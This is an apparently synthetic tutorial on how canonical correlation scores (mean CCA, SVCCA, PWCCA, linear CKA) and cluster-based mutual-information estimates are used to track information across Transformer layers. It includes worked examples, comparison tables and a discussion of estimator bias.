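# Measuring how information moves through Transformer layers with canonical correlation and mutual information

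## Token representations, layers, correlation and information

A Transformer is a neural network that turns text into a list of vectors, one for each word or part of a word, and revises those vectors many times before producing an output. It is the dominant architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, as the interpretability review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. Anyone who runs an open model can save all of these vectors, but each consists of several hundred or several thousand unlabeled numbers, and reading them directly reveals very little.

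Researchers have therefore turned to measures of statistical dependence. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares the vectors at one layer with the vectors at another. Mutual information compares the vectors at a layer with a label, such as the input word or the correct output word. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) plotted both measures against layer depth for three models with the same architecture but different prediction tasks. They took the differences between the curves as evidence of how a training objective shapes processing. Whether the curves support that conclusion is still disputed, and the answer depends on a few definitions.

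### From tokens to hidden states

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 32,000 entries in the models Voita and colleagues trained). Each token has a learned vector, called its embedding, and the network adds a second vector to it that marks the token's position in the sentence. At this stage, "bank" as the fifth token has the same vector whether the sentence is about rivers or loans.

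The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises them in two steps. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design with six layers and vectors of 512 numbers, and Voita and colleagues used the same sizes.

The first step, attention, moves content between positions. For each position, the layer computes three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies the query at one position by the keys at all the positions it can attend to, then converts the results into weights that sum to one. The output is the weighted average of the values. If the query at "bank" matches the key at "river", most of the output at "bank" comes from the value at "river". The 2017 design runs eight of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with vectors of 64 numbers.

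The second step is the feed-forward block, which transforms each position's vector separately and moves no content between positions. It expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero, and maps the result back to 512.

Neither step replaces the vector it starts from. Each adds its output to it. Writing h(i, l) for the vector at position i after layer l, and leaving out some rescaling, the update is

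m(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + attention output at position i

h(i, l) = m(i, l) + feed-forward output for m(i, l)

The vector h(i, l) is the hidden state, or token representation, and it is the object that all the measurements are about. Because of the additions, the hidden state at any depth is a running sum of the original embedding and everything that the layers below have contributed at that position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. (The rescaling complicates the picture slightly. Vaswani and colleagues normalised the vector after every addition, while most later models normalise the input to each block and leave the sum itself alone.)

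Because each layer adds its output to a running sum, it can easily leave existing information in place, but it can also cancel information by adding the negative of something already in the sum. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some attention heads and neurons do this, clearing room for other content. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore goes too far when it claims that the additive structure ensures that information survives from layer to layer.

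### Three objectives and what each asks of a token

The same stack of layers can learn quite different tasks. The top hidden state over "bank" in the sentence "The river bank was muddy" can serve as an example.

In language modelling (LM), the network predicts the next token, so it must predict "was" from this state. A final linear map turns the state vector into one score per vocabulary entry, which are then converted into probabilities. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, since otherwise the network could copy the answer.

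In masked language modelling (MLM), the state over "bank" must predict "bank" itself, using attention in both directions, even though the input may no longer contain the word. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the procedure that Voita and colleagues followed. Training picks 15% of the tokens at random for prediction, then replaces 80% of those with a mask marker and 10% with a random token, and leaves 10% unchanged. In a text of 1,000 tokens, that makes 120 masked, 15 replaced and 15 unchanged. The procedure doesn't mask every chosen token because the marker never appears when people later use the model. Since a token that looks normal may also be wrong, training encourages the network to check every word against its context.

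A machine translation (MT) Transformer has an encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the target sentence while attending to the encoder's top states. Voita and colleagues studied the encoder, where attention also runs in both directions. Unlike in the other tasks, the encoder state over "bank" doesn't directly produce an output word. It only has to help the decoder produce the right German word, "Ufer" or "Bank".

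LM differs from the other two in both its prediction target and the text available to each position, so either could explain why it behaves differently.

Under all three objectives, a hidden state feeds a prediction at its own position and also supplies content that other positions collect through attention. For example, the state at "river" may matter mostly for what it contributes to "bank". Voita and colleagues stress this double role, which is why applying ideas built for networks with one input vector and one output label to single tokens requires care.

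### Entropy, mutual information and correlation

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

in bits, or in nats if the logarithm is natural. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a two-headed coin has 0. A choice among 1,000 equally likely tokens has just under 10 bits.

Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable that comes from learning another:

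I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

where H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Murphy (2006), in *Information theory*, works through a small case. Pick a whole number from 1 to 8 at random and ask whether it is prime. Four of the eight are (2, 3, 5 and 7), so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Now suppose someone reveals whether the number is even. Among the even numbers one in four is prime, and among the odd ones three in four. Either way the answer has become a 75/25 bet, whose entropy is 0.8113 bits. The mutual information between "even" and "prime" is the difference, 0.1887 bits.

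Correlation measures how closely two numerical variables follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the correlation between "even" and "prime" in the same example is −0.5. The minus sign shows that even numbers are less often prime, which mutual information does not show. But correlation only measures linear dependence. If X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y is its square, X completely determines Y and their mutual information is 0.92 bits, but their correlation is zero.

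There is one well-behaved case in which the two measures carry the same message. For two variables that are jointly Gaussian (bell-shaped, with a linear relation between them), MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* gives the conversion

I(X;Y) = ½ log₂ [1 / (1 − ρ²)]

with ρ for the correlation. A correlation of 0.5 then corresponds to 0.21 bits and one of 0.9 to 1.20 bits. Hidden states come with no promise of being Gaussian, so outside this case a correlation score and an information score can move apart.

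Mutual information stays the same when a one-to-one function relabels either variable, whereas correlation changes unless the function only shifts or rescales the values. Mutual information is also defined for variables that aren't numbers, such as words. Researchers therefore use it to compare a layer with word identity, which is a label. To compare two layers, which are both sets of vectors, researchers can use CCA, which extends correlation from single numbers to vectors.

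The formula for mutual information uses probabilities, which are hard to estimate for vectors of 512 decimal numbers because the same vector hardly ever occurs twice. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) warns that estimates of mutual information between such vectors have high variance. Researchers usually sort the vectors into groups and compute the information in the group labels instead, which is a different quantity from the information in the vectors.

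### Why a token can gain information when a layer cannot

Suppose that Z depends on X only through Y, as when a clerk writes a summary (Z) from a report (Y) about an event (X) that the clerk never saw. The data-processing inequality is the theorem that

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The summary cannot hold more information about the event than the report did. The two amounts are equal when the last step keeps everything relevant to X, as a reversible step always does.

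Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied the theorem to neural networks. Each layer computes its output only from the layer below, so once a layer loses information about the correct output, later layers cannot recover it. In a Transformer encoder, the same argument applies to the whole layer, meaning the hidden states at all positions together. If measured correctly, the information these states jointly contain about any input word or the correct output cannot increase with depth.

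The theorem does not apply to a single position. The state h(i, l) depends on h(i, l−1) and also, through attention, on the states at other positions, so the states at one position don't form the chain that the theorem requires. The masked model is the plainest example. The vector for the mask marker is the same whatever word it hides, so the masked state starts with no information about the missing word except what the position gives away. By the top layer it has to predict that word, and all the information it has gained about the word comes from the surrounding tokens.

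*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that in a language model, the feed-forward block processes each position independently, while attention heads draw on the current and all preceding positions. The data-processing inequality therefore applies to the feed-forward step even for a single token, so only attention can increase the information at a position.

A toy case shows the difference between measuring one position and measuring the whole layer. Let the input be two tokens, each an independent coin flip, with A in position 1 and B in position 2. At the start, position 1 holds 1 bit about A and position 2 holds none. The first layer copies A into unused dimensions at position 2, the second erases it from position 1, and the third copies it back. From the input through the third layer, position 1 holds 1, 1, 0 and 1 bits about A. The whole layer holds 1 bit throughout, so the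 theorem is not violated.

This is how Voita and colleagues explain why, in their masked model, the estimated information about the input token falls over the lower layers and rises again near the top. They point out that such a curve would be impossible for an entire layer. In a left-to-right language model, position 1 in the toy case could not read from position 2, so a lost token identity could return only to the extent that earlier words allow a guess at it.

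### The information bottleneck and probes

Voita and colleagues took their expectations about the curves from the information bottleneck, an idea that Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, proposed as a definition of relevance. Their example is speech. A recording contains far more information than a transcript of the words, most of it about the voice, the room and the microphone. If the words are what matters, a good summary keeps the information about the words and drops the rest. Formally, one looks for a summary T of an input X that minimises

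I(T;X) − β I(T;Y)

where Y is the thing to predict and β sets the exchange rate. At β = 0 the best summary throws everything away, and as β grows it keeps finer and finer detail. Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed that the layers of a deep network ought to approach this optimum step by step. If they are right, the choice of Y determines what the layers discard, and networks with different objectives should show different curves. The principle concerns the best possible summary, though. That ordinary training finds anything close to it is an extra, empirical claim.

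A more direct way to test what a hidden state contains is to train a probe, a small model (often a single linear map) that takes hidden states as input and predicts some property, such as the part of speech or the previous word. Low error on new examples shows that the hidden states contain the property in a form the probe can use. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) trained linear probes on each layer of several language models. In the standard 12-layer Transformer, the error score for recovering the previous token rose from 2.16 at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12, so the previous token was much harder to recover at the final layer. When error is high, the information may be gone, or it may be in a form that a linear map cannot extract.

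### What the dispute is about

If a curve of mutual information with the input token drops sharply at layer 4, some researchers conclude that layer 4 discards details of the input that the prediction does not need. Voita and colleagues read their curves this way, and the practice continues. *The Generalization Ridge* (2025) measured information about the target text across the layers of language models. It interprets the early and intermediate layers as forming task-relevant representations and the later ones as compressing them.

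Others interpret a fall in estimated mutual information as a change in geometry. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) surveys results on deterministic networks, where the true mutual information between input and layer typically does not fall. According to the survey, the estimate falls because vectors for similar inputs cluster together. The drop at layer 4 would then mean that the vectors for different tokens had moved closer together, with the token still recoverable in principle.

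The remaining camp argues that neither reading answers where a computation happens. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two easily confused aims, decoding the information stored in a representation and finding the inputs or components responsible for a prediction. Dependence scores serve the first aim. These critics hold that the second requires a researcher to intervene by removing or altering something at layer 4 and checking whether the output changes.

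## How canonical correlation scores are computed

To compare layers 3 and 4 of a model, a researcher feeds it whole sentences and saves the hidden state of every token at both layers. This gives two matrices, X and Y, with one row per token and one column per dimension of the hidden state. Each row must describe the same token in the same sentence in both matrices. Voita and colleagues collected more than 100,000 tokens this way. X and Y can also come from different models. For example, Voita and colleagues compared each layer of their language model with the same layer of the translation encoder, using the same tokens.

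CCA computes a list of correlations from the two matrices, and these correlations are then combined into one score. The list has had a standard definition since Harold Hotelling introduced CCA in 1936, but researchers disagree about how to summarise it.

### From two layers to a list of correlations

CCA looks for a weighted sum of the columns of X and a weighted sum of the columns of Y that rise and fall together across tokens as closely as possible. If w and s hold the two sets of weights, the quantity to maximise is the ordinary correlation between the two sums:

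ρ = wᵀ Σ_XY s / √(wᵀ Σ_XX w · sᵀ Σ_YY s)

Here Σ_XX and Σ_YY are the covariance matrices of the two layers, and Σ_XY holds the covariance of every column of X with every column of Y. After the best pair comes the next best pair whose sums are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and so on until the smaller layer runs out of dimensions. Two layers of 512 dimensions give 512 canonical correlations, in descending order. (If the layers are jointly Gaussian, this list also fixes the mutual information between them.)

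Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, set out how to get the whole list at once. Start by centring each matrix, which means subtracting the mean of every column. Then whiten each one: rotate and rescale it until every direction has a variance of 1 and no two directions are correlated. Multiplying X by Σ_XX^(−1/2) does this. The covariances between the two whitened layers form the matrix

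M = Σ_XX^(−1/2) Σ_XY Σ_YY^(−1/2)

The last step is a singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation:

M = U Λ Vᵀ

The stretches on the diagonal of Λ are the canonical correlations. Each column uᵢ of U gives a canonical variable hᵢ = X Σ_XX^(−1/2) uᵢ, which has one value per token. The solution is closed-form, so nothing has to be trained. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025), which applies CCA to speech models, mentions this as an advantage over trained probes.

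A two-dimensional example illustrates the steps. Suppose layer X has two uncorrelated coordinates, a large one with variance 100 and a small one with variance 1. The next layer, Y, keeps the large coordinate and replaces the small one with independent noise, also of variance 1. Whitening divides the large coordinate by 10 in both layers and leaves the small one unchanged. The large coordinate of X correlates perfectly with its copy in Y, and the small one is uncorrelated with both coordinates of Y. The cross-covariance matrix of the whitened layers, M, therefore has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros everywhere else, so the canonical correlations are 1 and 0.

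M does not show that one coordinate had a hundred times the variance of the other. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists who use CCA to compare brain regions, warns that two regions can be highly correlated along an axis that explains very little of the variability in either the response or the output region as a whole.

With real data, the correlation of 0 would come out slightly positive by chance, and these chance correlations add up over hundreds of dimensions. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that if two layers are independent and each has uncorrelated dimensions with unit variance, the squared covariances between them sum to d_X d_Y / (n − 1) on average, where d_X and d_Y are the widths of the layers and n is the number of samples. For two layers of 512 dimensions, the average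 squared correlation is about 0.51 with 1,000 tokens and about 0.005 with 100,000. A raw score from a small sample can therefore be high even when the layers are unrelated. With no more tokens than dimensions, CCA cannot tell layers apart. To correct for chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the rows of one matrix so that the tokens no longer match, recompute the score many times, and set the zero point at a level that the shuffled scores rarely exceed.

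### Mean CCA and SVCCA

The simplest summary is the average of the list:

mean CCA = (1/c) Σ ρᵢ

where c is the number of dimensions in the smaller layer. In the example it is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Some researchers average the squared correlations instead, which here also gives 0.5.

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) brought this average to the study of neural networks in *SVCCA*, but they thought raw layers were too noisy for it. Their method, singular vector CCA, first runs an SVD on each layer separately and keeps the directions that together account for 99% of the layer's variance. It then runs CCA on those directions and takes the mean of the correlations.

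The SVCCA paper uses a thought experiment to justify applying an SVD to each layer before CCA. Layer A has 50 dimensions. Layers B and C each have 200, of which 50 match A exactly. The other 150 are noise in B but hold useful information that A lacks in C. CCA finds 50 correlations of 1 whether it compares A with B or A with C, although A is a good summary of B and a poor one of C. An SVD can distinguish B from C provided the noise is weak, because about 50 directions then capture 99% of B's variance. Even after the SVD removes the remaining directions, the average correlation is 1 in both comparisons because it divides by the size of the smaller layer, so only the number of directions kept differs.

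Raghu and colleagues also had evidence that most directions in a layer are dispensable. They trained two image classifiers from different random starting points, used SVCCA to find the directions that corresponding layers shared, and then restricted a layer to its top few shared directions without retraining. In a fully connected layer of 512 neurons, the first 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512. Matching that accuracy with randomly chosen neurons, or with the most active ones, took far more than 25.

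SVCCA's weak point is that its score depends on the cutoff, so two scores are comparable only if their cutoffs match. In the two-coordinate example, the large coordinate accounts for 100/101 of the variance, or 99.01%, so a 99% threshold discards the small one. SVCCA then compares the large coordinate with its copy and returns 1. But the formula in the SVCCA paper's own appendix applies the 99% to the sum of the singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations rather than variances. The large coordinate then accounts for only 10/11 of the total, or 91%, so SVCCA keeps both coordinates and returns 0.5. Other users fix the number of directions in advance. Ecco's *Analysis*, the documentation of a software library that implements these scores, gives a default of 20, and *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) keeps ten.

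### PWCCA

Morcos and colleagues, including Raghu, objected to using the mean because it counts every direction in the list equally. To test whether equal weighting was reasonable, they saved the layers of image classifiers and recurrent language models (an older design that reads text one token at a time) throughout training, then used CCA to compare each saved copy with the final version of the same layer.

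In each training run, many of the canonical correlations kept changing long after performance had levelled off close to its final value. To find out whether particular directions were responsible, Morcos and colleagues compared a layer early in training with the same layer halfway through. They picked the 100 most correlated directions and the 100 least correlated, and followed both groups through the rest of the run. The most correlated directions remained stable, while the least correlated quickly lost their correlation with later versions of the layer.

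Morcos and colleagues inferred that the unstable directions are probably noise that the network doesn't need. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Steady performance shows that the network didn't need the directions to stay fixed, but the layers above may have kept using them by adjusting as they changed. Deleting the directions and measuring accuracy, much as Raghu and colleagues had done, would test this more directly.

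Their remedy, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

PWCCA = Σ αᵢ ρᵢ / Σ αᵢ

Here xⱼ is the j-th column of X, and the angle brackets mean multiplying two columns token by token and adding the products. The canonical variables all have the same length, so a large αᵢ means hᵢ accounts for a lot of the activity in the original columns. The PWCCA distance is one minus this score. In the two-coordinate example, the weights have the same 10-to-1 ratio as the standard deviations, so the score is 10/11, or about 0.91, and the distance is about 0.09.

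To test the method, Morcos and colleagues built pairs of artificial layers with 200 dimensions and 2,000 data points. The two layers shared a signal of 20 to 199 dimensions, and independent noise filled the rest. As the signal's share shrank, the unweighted mean fell sharply, PWCCA stayed nearly level, and SVCCA fell in between. However, they made the noise weaker than the signal. They defend that choice by citing work on compressing networks, where low-magnitude weights can often be removed without much harm. If a network did rely on a weak direction, losing it would barely change the PWCCA score.

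They also considered using Bartlett's statistical test to estimate how many of the correlations are significant, then averaging only those, but they decided against it because the test required too much computation.

PWCCA depends on the order of the two layers, because the weights come from X alone. Swapping the layers makes no difference in the example, since both have variances of 100 and 1. If the noise in Y instead has a variance of 100, the score is still 0.91 with weights from X, but it falls to 0.5 with weights from Y, because the copied coordinate and the noise then count equally. The scores differ because Y preserves most of the activity in X, while half of the activity in Y is new. Morcos and colleagues therefore call the result a pseudo-distance, and a reported PWCCA distance between layers 3 and 4 is incomplete unless it states which layer supplied the weights. Kornblith, Norouzi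 and colleagues (2019) worked around this in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* by computing the score in both directions and adding the two.

### Linear regression and linear CKA

An older way to compare two tables is to predict one from the other. Fit every column of X by linear regression on the columns of Y, and take the share of the total variance in X that the fit explains:

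R² = 1 − (squared prediction error) / (total variance of X)

with both quantities summed over all tokens and columns. In the example, Y predicts the large coordinate perfectly and the small one not at all, so R² is 100/101, or about 0.99. Like PWCCA, it depends on which layer plays which part. Kornblith and colleagues prove that the resemblance goes further. Square the dot products in the PWCCA weights, square the correlations as well, and the formula becomes R² exactly (provided that X has no more dimensions than Y). PWCCA is therefore close to a regression score in which large-variance directions count for somewhat less.

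Kornblith and colleagues themselves recommend linear centered kernel alignment (CKA). It starts from pairs of tokens instead of pairs of directions. For each layer, take the dot product between the centred hidden states of every two tokens, which gives a large table of similarities. CKA measures how well the two tables agree, and it simplifies to

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. There is no whitening step, so variance counts in full. In the example the score is 100² / (100² + 1²), or about 0.9999. Unlike PWCCA and R², it is the same in either direction.

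Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA and the mean squared CCA correlation are nearly the same sum. Both can be computed from each layer's principal components, the perpendicular directions along which it varies most, next most and so on. The mean squared CCA correlation is the sum of the squared overlaps between every component of X and every component of Y, divided by the number of dimensions in the smaller layer. CKA multiplies each squared overlap by the variances of the two components before adding them up, then normalises the total.

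### How the choice of score decides what counts as change

In the example so far, the next layer keeps the large coordinate. Suppose it instead keeps the small one and replaces the large one with independent noise of variance 100. The canonical correlations are again 1 and 0, but now the 1 belongs to the small coordinate. The table gives the scores for both versions. Its last column gives the scores for the original version with the second coordinate multiplied by 10 in both layers, so that all the variances are 100.

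| Score | Keeps the large coordinate | Keeps the small coordinate | Keeps the large one, second coordinate scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA (99% of variance) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| PWCCA | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| R² | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Linear CKA | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |

In every case the layer preserves one coordinate and destroys the other. Mean CCA weights the two coordinates equally, while PWCCA gives the large one 10 times as much weight as the small one, R² 100 times and linear CKA 10,000 times. By mean CCA, half of the layer has therefore changed, whichever coordinate is preserved. By linear CKA, almost nothing has changed if the large coordinate is preserved, and almost everything has if the small one is.

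Which of these is right depends on what the coordinates are used for, which the two matrices don't show. If only the small coordinate encodes whether a sentence is negated, losing it could ruin a translation, yet the CKA score would still be 0.9999. If the small coordinate is leftover noise, the mean CCA of 0.5 is misleadingly low.

The choice of summary matters in trained networks too. Morcos and colleagues tracked a deeper recurrent language model through training and found with PWCCA that its lower layers settled into their final form before the upper ones. The unweighted mean gave a noticeably different result. They took this as evidence that proper weighting is important, but it is equally evidence that findings about which layers change, and when, can depend on how the correlations are summarized.

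### What each score is invariant to

A score is invariant to a transformation if applying it to a layer leaves the score unchanged. All five scores are invariant to adding a constant vector to every hidden state, because they centre the data, and to multiplying a whole layer by one positive number. They differ on two broader kinds of transformation, rotations and invertible linear maps. A rotation turns the axes but preserves the distances between tokens, while an invertible linear map can also stretch some directions and squeeze others, as long as it flattens none completely.

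| Score | Rotation | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | Yes | Yes |
| SVCCA | Yes | Only if the same directions survive the cutoff |
| PWCCA | Only of Y | Only of Y |
| R² (predicting X from Y) | Yes | Only of Y |
| Linear CKA | Yes | No |

PWCCA is the odd entry because its weights use absolute values, so it can change when X is only rotated. For example, suppose a layer has three uncorrelated coordinates of unit variance, whose canonical correlations with the next layer are 1, 0.5 and 0. All three weights are 1, and PWCCA is 0.5. If the first two coordinates are rotated by 45 degrees, the first two canonical variables each overlap with two columns instead of one. Their weights grow to 1.41 while the third stays at 1, and the score rises to 0.55, although the layer's geometry hasn't changed. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such measures by Klabunde,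 Schumacher and colleagues (2023), also lists PWCCA as sensitive to the order of the dimensions. This looks like a mistake, since each weight is a sum over all the columns and their order doesn't affect the sum.

Klabunde and colleagues recommend first deciding which layers should count as equivalent, then choosing a score with exactly the matching invariances. Raghu and colleagues wanted invariance to every invertible linear map because the next layer can undo such a map. If one layer's output is multiplied by an invertible matrix A, the next layer can multiply its weights by the inverse of A, which leaves the network's final output unchanged.

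Kornblith and colleagues reply that this describes what a network could do, but that training does not treat all linear maps alike. In linear models, gradient descent learns first along the directions with the most variance. Networks trained from different random starting points also end up with similar large principal components, which would be surprising if scale had no meaning. This is a good argument against discarding scale altogether, but it does not establish that a direction's importance grows in proportion to its variance, let alone to the square of its variance.

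Kornblith and colleagues trained ten Transformer encoders for English-to-German translation and compared their sublayers on 75,804 tokens. Before each attention or feed-forward step, these encoders normalise the hidden state and then multiply each dimension by its own learned constant. CCA similarities are the same before and after that multiplication, but after it, linear CKA is consistently higher among the inputs to attention steps than between those inputs and the inputs to feed-forward steps. For image networks, Google's *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the code that accompanied the SVCCA and PWCCA papers, describes batch normalisation layers as "representationally identical to the previous layer", since they only shift and rescale each dimension.

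Voita and colleagues plotted PWCCA distance, which is zero whenever Y is an invertible linear map of X. Every canonical correlation is then 1, so their weighted average is 1 whatever the weights. For example, if a Transformer layer's update were exactly twice the state it started from, the hidden state would triple in length but the PWCCA distance would be zero. Only the part of an update that the old state doesn't predict linearly can produce a distance, such as new content from other tokens or the nonlinear output of the feed-forward block. If a direction has variance 1 and the layer adds an uncorrelated update of variance 1, the correlation between the old and new states along that direction drops to 1/√2, or about 0.71.

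Kornblith and colleagues reject mutual information for comparing layers because it is invariant under every one-to-one function, a broader invariance than that of canonical correlation. If every layer of a network is invertible, the mutual information between any two layers equals the entropy of the input, no matter what the layers compute.

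## How the mutual information between a token and a layer is estimated

Canonical correlations can be computed directly from the covariance matrices of two layers, but mutual information requires probabilities, which are hard to estimate because hidden states rarely repeat. If a researcher saved the states of 5 million tokens at layer 4 and counted each distinct vector as a separate outcome, the vector would almost always identify the token. The estimate would then equal the full entropy of the tokens at any layer of any model, even an untrained one. To get an estimate that can differ between layers and models, the researcher has to either sort the states into groups large enough to count or fit a model to their distribution.

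### Why binning each neuron fails

The information curves that inspired Voita and colleagues came from Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), who divided the range of each neuron's activation into bins and treated a layer's list of bin numbers as a single symbol. Their layers had at most 12 neurons, which with two bins each give 4,096 possible symbols, few enough for a modest dataset to cover. A layer of 512 neurons with two bins each gives 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴. Nearly all of the 5 million states would then have a unique symbol, and the estimate would return to the full token entropy.

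In principle, finer bins are better. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) shows that the mutual information between two continuous variables is the supremum over all ways of binning them. Any fixed set of bins therefore gives a lower bound, which also follows from the data-processing inequality because the bin is computed from the state. *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information* (Paninski, 2003) adds the condition that the bins must not depend on the data. These results concern true probabilities. When the probabilities are estimated from a finite sample, coarse bins lose information, and fine bins each contain too few states for the estimates to be reliable.

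### The cluster-based estimate

Voita and colleagues put the bins where the states are. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Take the 1,000 most frequent tokens and collect the hidden states of 5 million occurrences at one layer.
2. Sort the states into 10,000 clusters with k-means, which assigns each state to the nearest of 10,000 centres, moves each centre to the mean of its states, and repeats. (The mini-batch version they used updates the centres from small random batches.)
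3. Count how often each token falls into each cluster.
4. Put the counts into the formula for mutual information as if they were probabilities.

The last step is the plug-in estimate:

Î(T;C) = Σ (n_tc / N) log₂ [ n_tc N / (n_t n_c) ]

Here n_tc is the number of times token t falls into cluster c, n_t and n_c are the totals for that token and cluster, and N is the number of states. Clusters hold 500 states on average, and there are ten times as many clusters as token types, so a token can fall into several clusters depending on its context. The researchers repeated this for each layer of their three models. To measure information about output tokens, they used the same estimate but kept only occurrences whose input and output tokens were both among the 1,000.

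A small example has 200 hidden states, 100 from "cat" and 100 from "dog", grouped into two clusters. If one cluster holds all the "cat" states and the other all the "dog" states, the cluster identifies the token, and the estimate is 1 bit. If one cluster holds 75 "cat" states and 25 "dog" states, and the other holds the reverse, the estimate is 0.19 bits, as in the earlier example of even and prime numbers. If each cluster holds 50 of each, the estimate is 0 bits.

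The result depends heavily on the number of clusters. A single cluster always gives 0, however well the layer separates the two words. At the other extreme, 200 clusters with one state each always give 1 bit, even if someone shuffles the labels so that states and tokens have nothing to do with each other. The rise is gradual. With shuffled labels, two clusters of equal size give an average of about 0.004 bits, 20 give 0.07, and 100 clusters of two states each give 0.50. (A random pair has the same label about half the time, and each such pair looks like a perfect cluster.)

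The estimate is therefore too low with too few clusters and too high with too many. Too few clusters also cap the estimate, because mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable. With 100 clusters the estimate can be at most 4.6 nats, while the identity of a token drawn from 1,000 equally common ones amounts to 6.9 nats. With 10,000 clusters the cap is 9.2 nats, which is high enough not to limit the estimate.

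Clustering also makes the estimate depend on the scale of the coordinates, whereas rescaling them leaves the true mutual information unchanged. K-means groups states by distance, so it tends to split them along the directions of largest variance. Suppose one coordinate is always +1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", while a second coordinate, with a standard deviation of 10, varies independently of the word. Two clusters will split the states along the second coordinate, and the estimate will be close to 0. If the first coordinate is multiplied by 100, the same procedure returns 1 bit, even though the state determines the word perfectly in both cases. This sensitivity is central to the later argument over what a falling estimate means in a deterministic network.

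### Other ways to form the groups

Later researchers have replaced k-means with other ways of grouping hidden states. *Internal Planning in Language Models* trains a small network, a VQ-VAE, to compress the hidden states from chosen blocks into one entry of a learned codebook, then counts how often each pair of entries occurs. The compression is deliberately coarse because hidden states also carry small variations from token position and normalisation, which matter for reproducing the exact output but not for studying planning.

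*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) uses a soft quantisation that spreads each state over several groups. Averaging over all states gives one distribution over the groups, and averaging over the states of a particular token gives another. Mutual information measures how much the two distributions differ. The method also works for longer contexts, for example by averaging only the states of "bank" when it follows "river", but each extra word of context leaves fewer states to average.

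In networks built only from linear maps and ReLUs (units that set negative values to zero), the network itself determines how inputs are grouped. Each input switches on a particular set of units, and all inputs with the same pattern pass through the same linear function. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) counts these patterns instead of clusters. In deeper layers almost every input has its own pattern, so the estimate approaches the entropy of the labels whether or not the network has learned anything. To check for this, the paper reports the number of occupied groups divided by the number of samples, and the share of groups with a single member, alongside each estimate. Attention is not piecewise linear, so the method doesn't carry over to Transformers unchanged, but its main problem does. For Voita and colleagues, the ratio of groups to samples is at most 0.002,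 which is comfortably low.

### Bias from a finite sample

A low ratio of clusters to samples is not quite enough for a reliable estimate, because the formula also uses the count for each of the 10 million combinations of token and cluster. Five million samples provide an average of only half an observation per combination.

Sparse counts matter because they make a distribution look less spread out than it is. Flip a fair coin twice and estimate its entropy from the two results. Half the time they agree and the estimate is 0 bits, and half the time they differ and it is 1 bit. The average is 0.5 bits, although the true entropy is 1. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) derives the size of the effect to first order. With K possible outcomes and N samples, the plug-in entropy falls short on average by

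(K − 1) / 2N nats

Adding this amount back is the Miller-Madow correction. Mutual information equals H(T) + H(C) − H(T,C), and the joint entropy has by far the most outcomes, so its shortfall usually dominates and pushes the information estimate up. If every token can fall into every cluster, the net upward bias is

(1,000 − 1)(10,000 − 1) / (2 × 5,000,000) ≈ 1.0 nat

or 1.4 bits. A layer whose clusters had no relation to the tokens would still score about 1 nat, out of a possible 6.9.

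The bias varies by layer, though. If each cluster contained only one token type, only 10,000 combinations would occur and the bias would be about −0.0001 nats. With 20 types per cluster, it would be 0.02 nats. Bias therefore raises the estimate more at layers that mix tokens together than at layers that keep them apart. If every layer has the same number of samples and clusters, finite-sample bias should make a real fall in the 2019 curves look shallower, and is unlikely to create a false one.

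How far can one trust the correction itself? Suppose that tokens and clusters are independent and all 10 million combinations equally likely, so that the true information is zero. The average estimate can then be worked out directly and compared with the formula:

| Samples | Average estimate | Correction, all combinations | Correction, occupied combinations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000,000 | 1.01 nats | 1.00 | 0.39 |
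| 500,000 | 3.0 nats | 10.0 | 0.48 |

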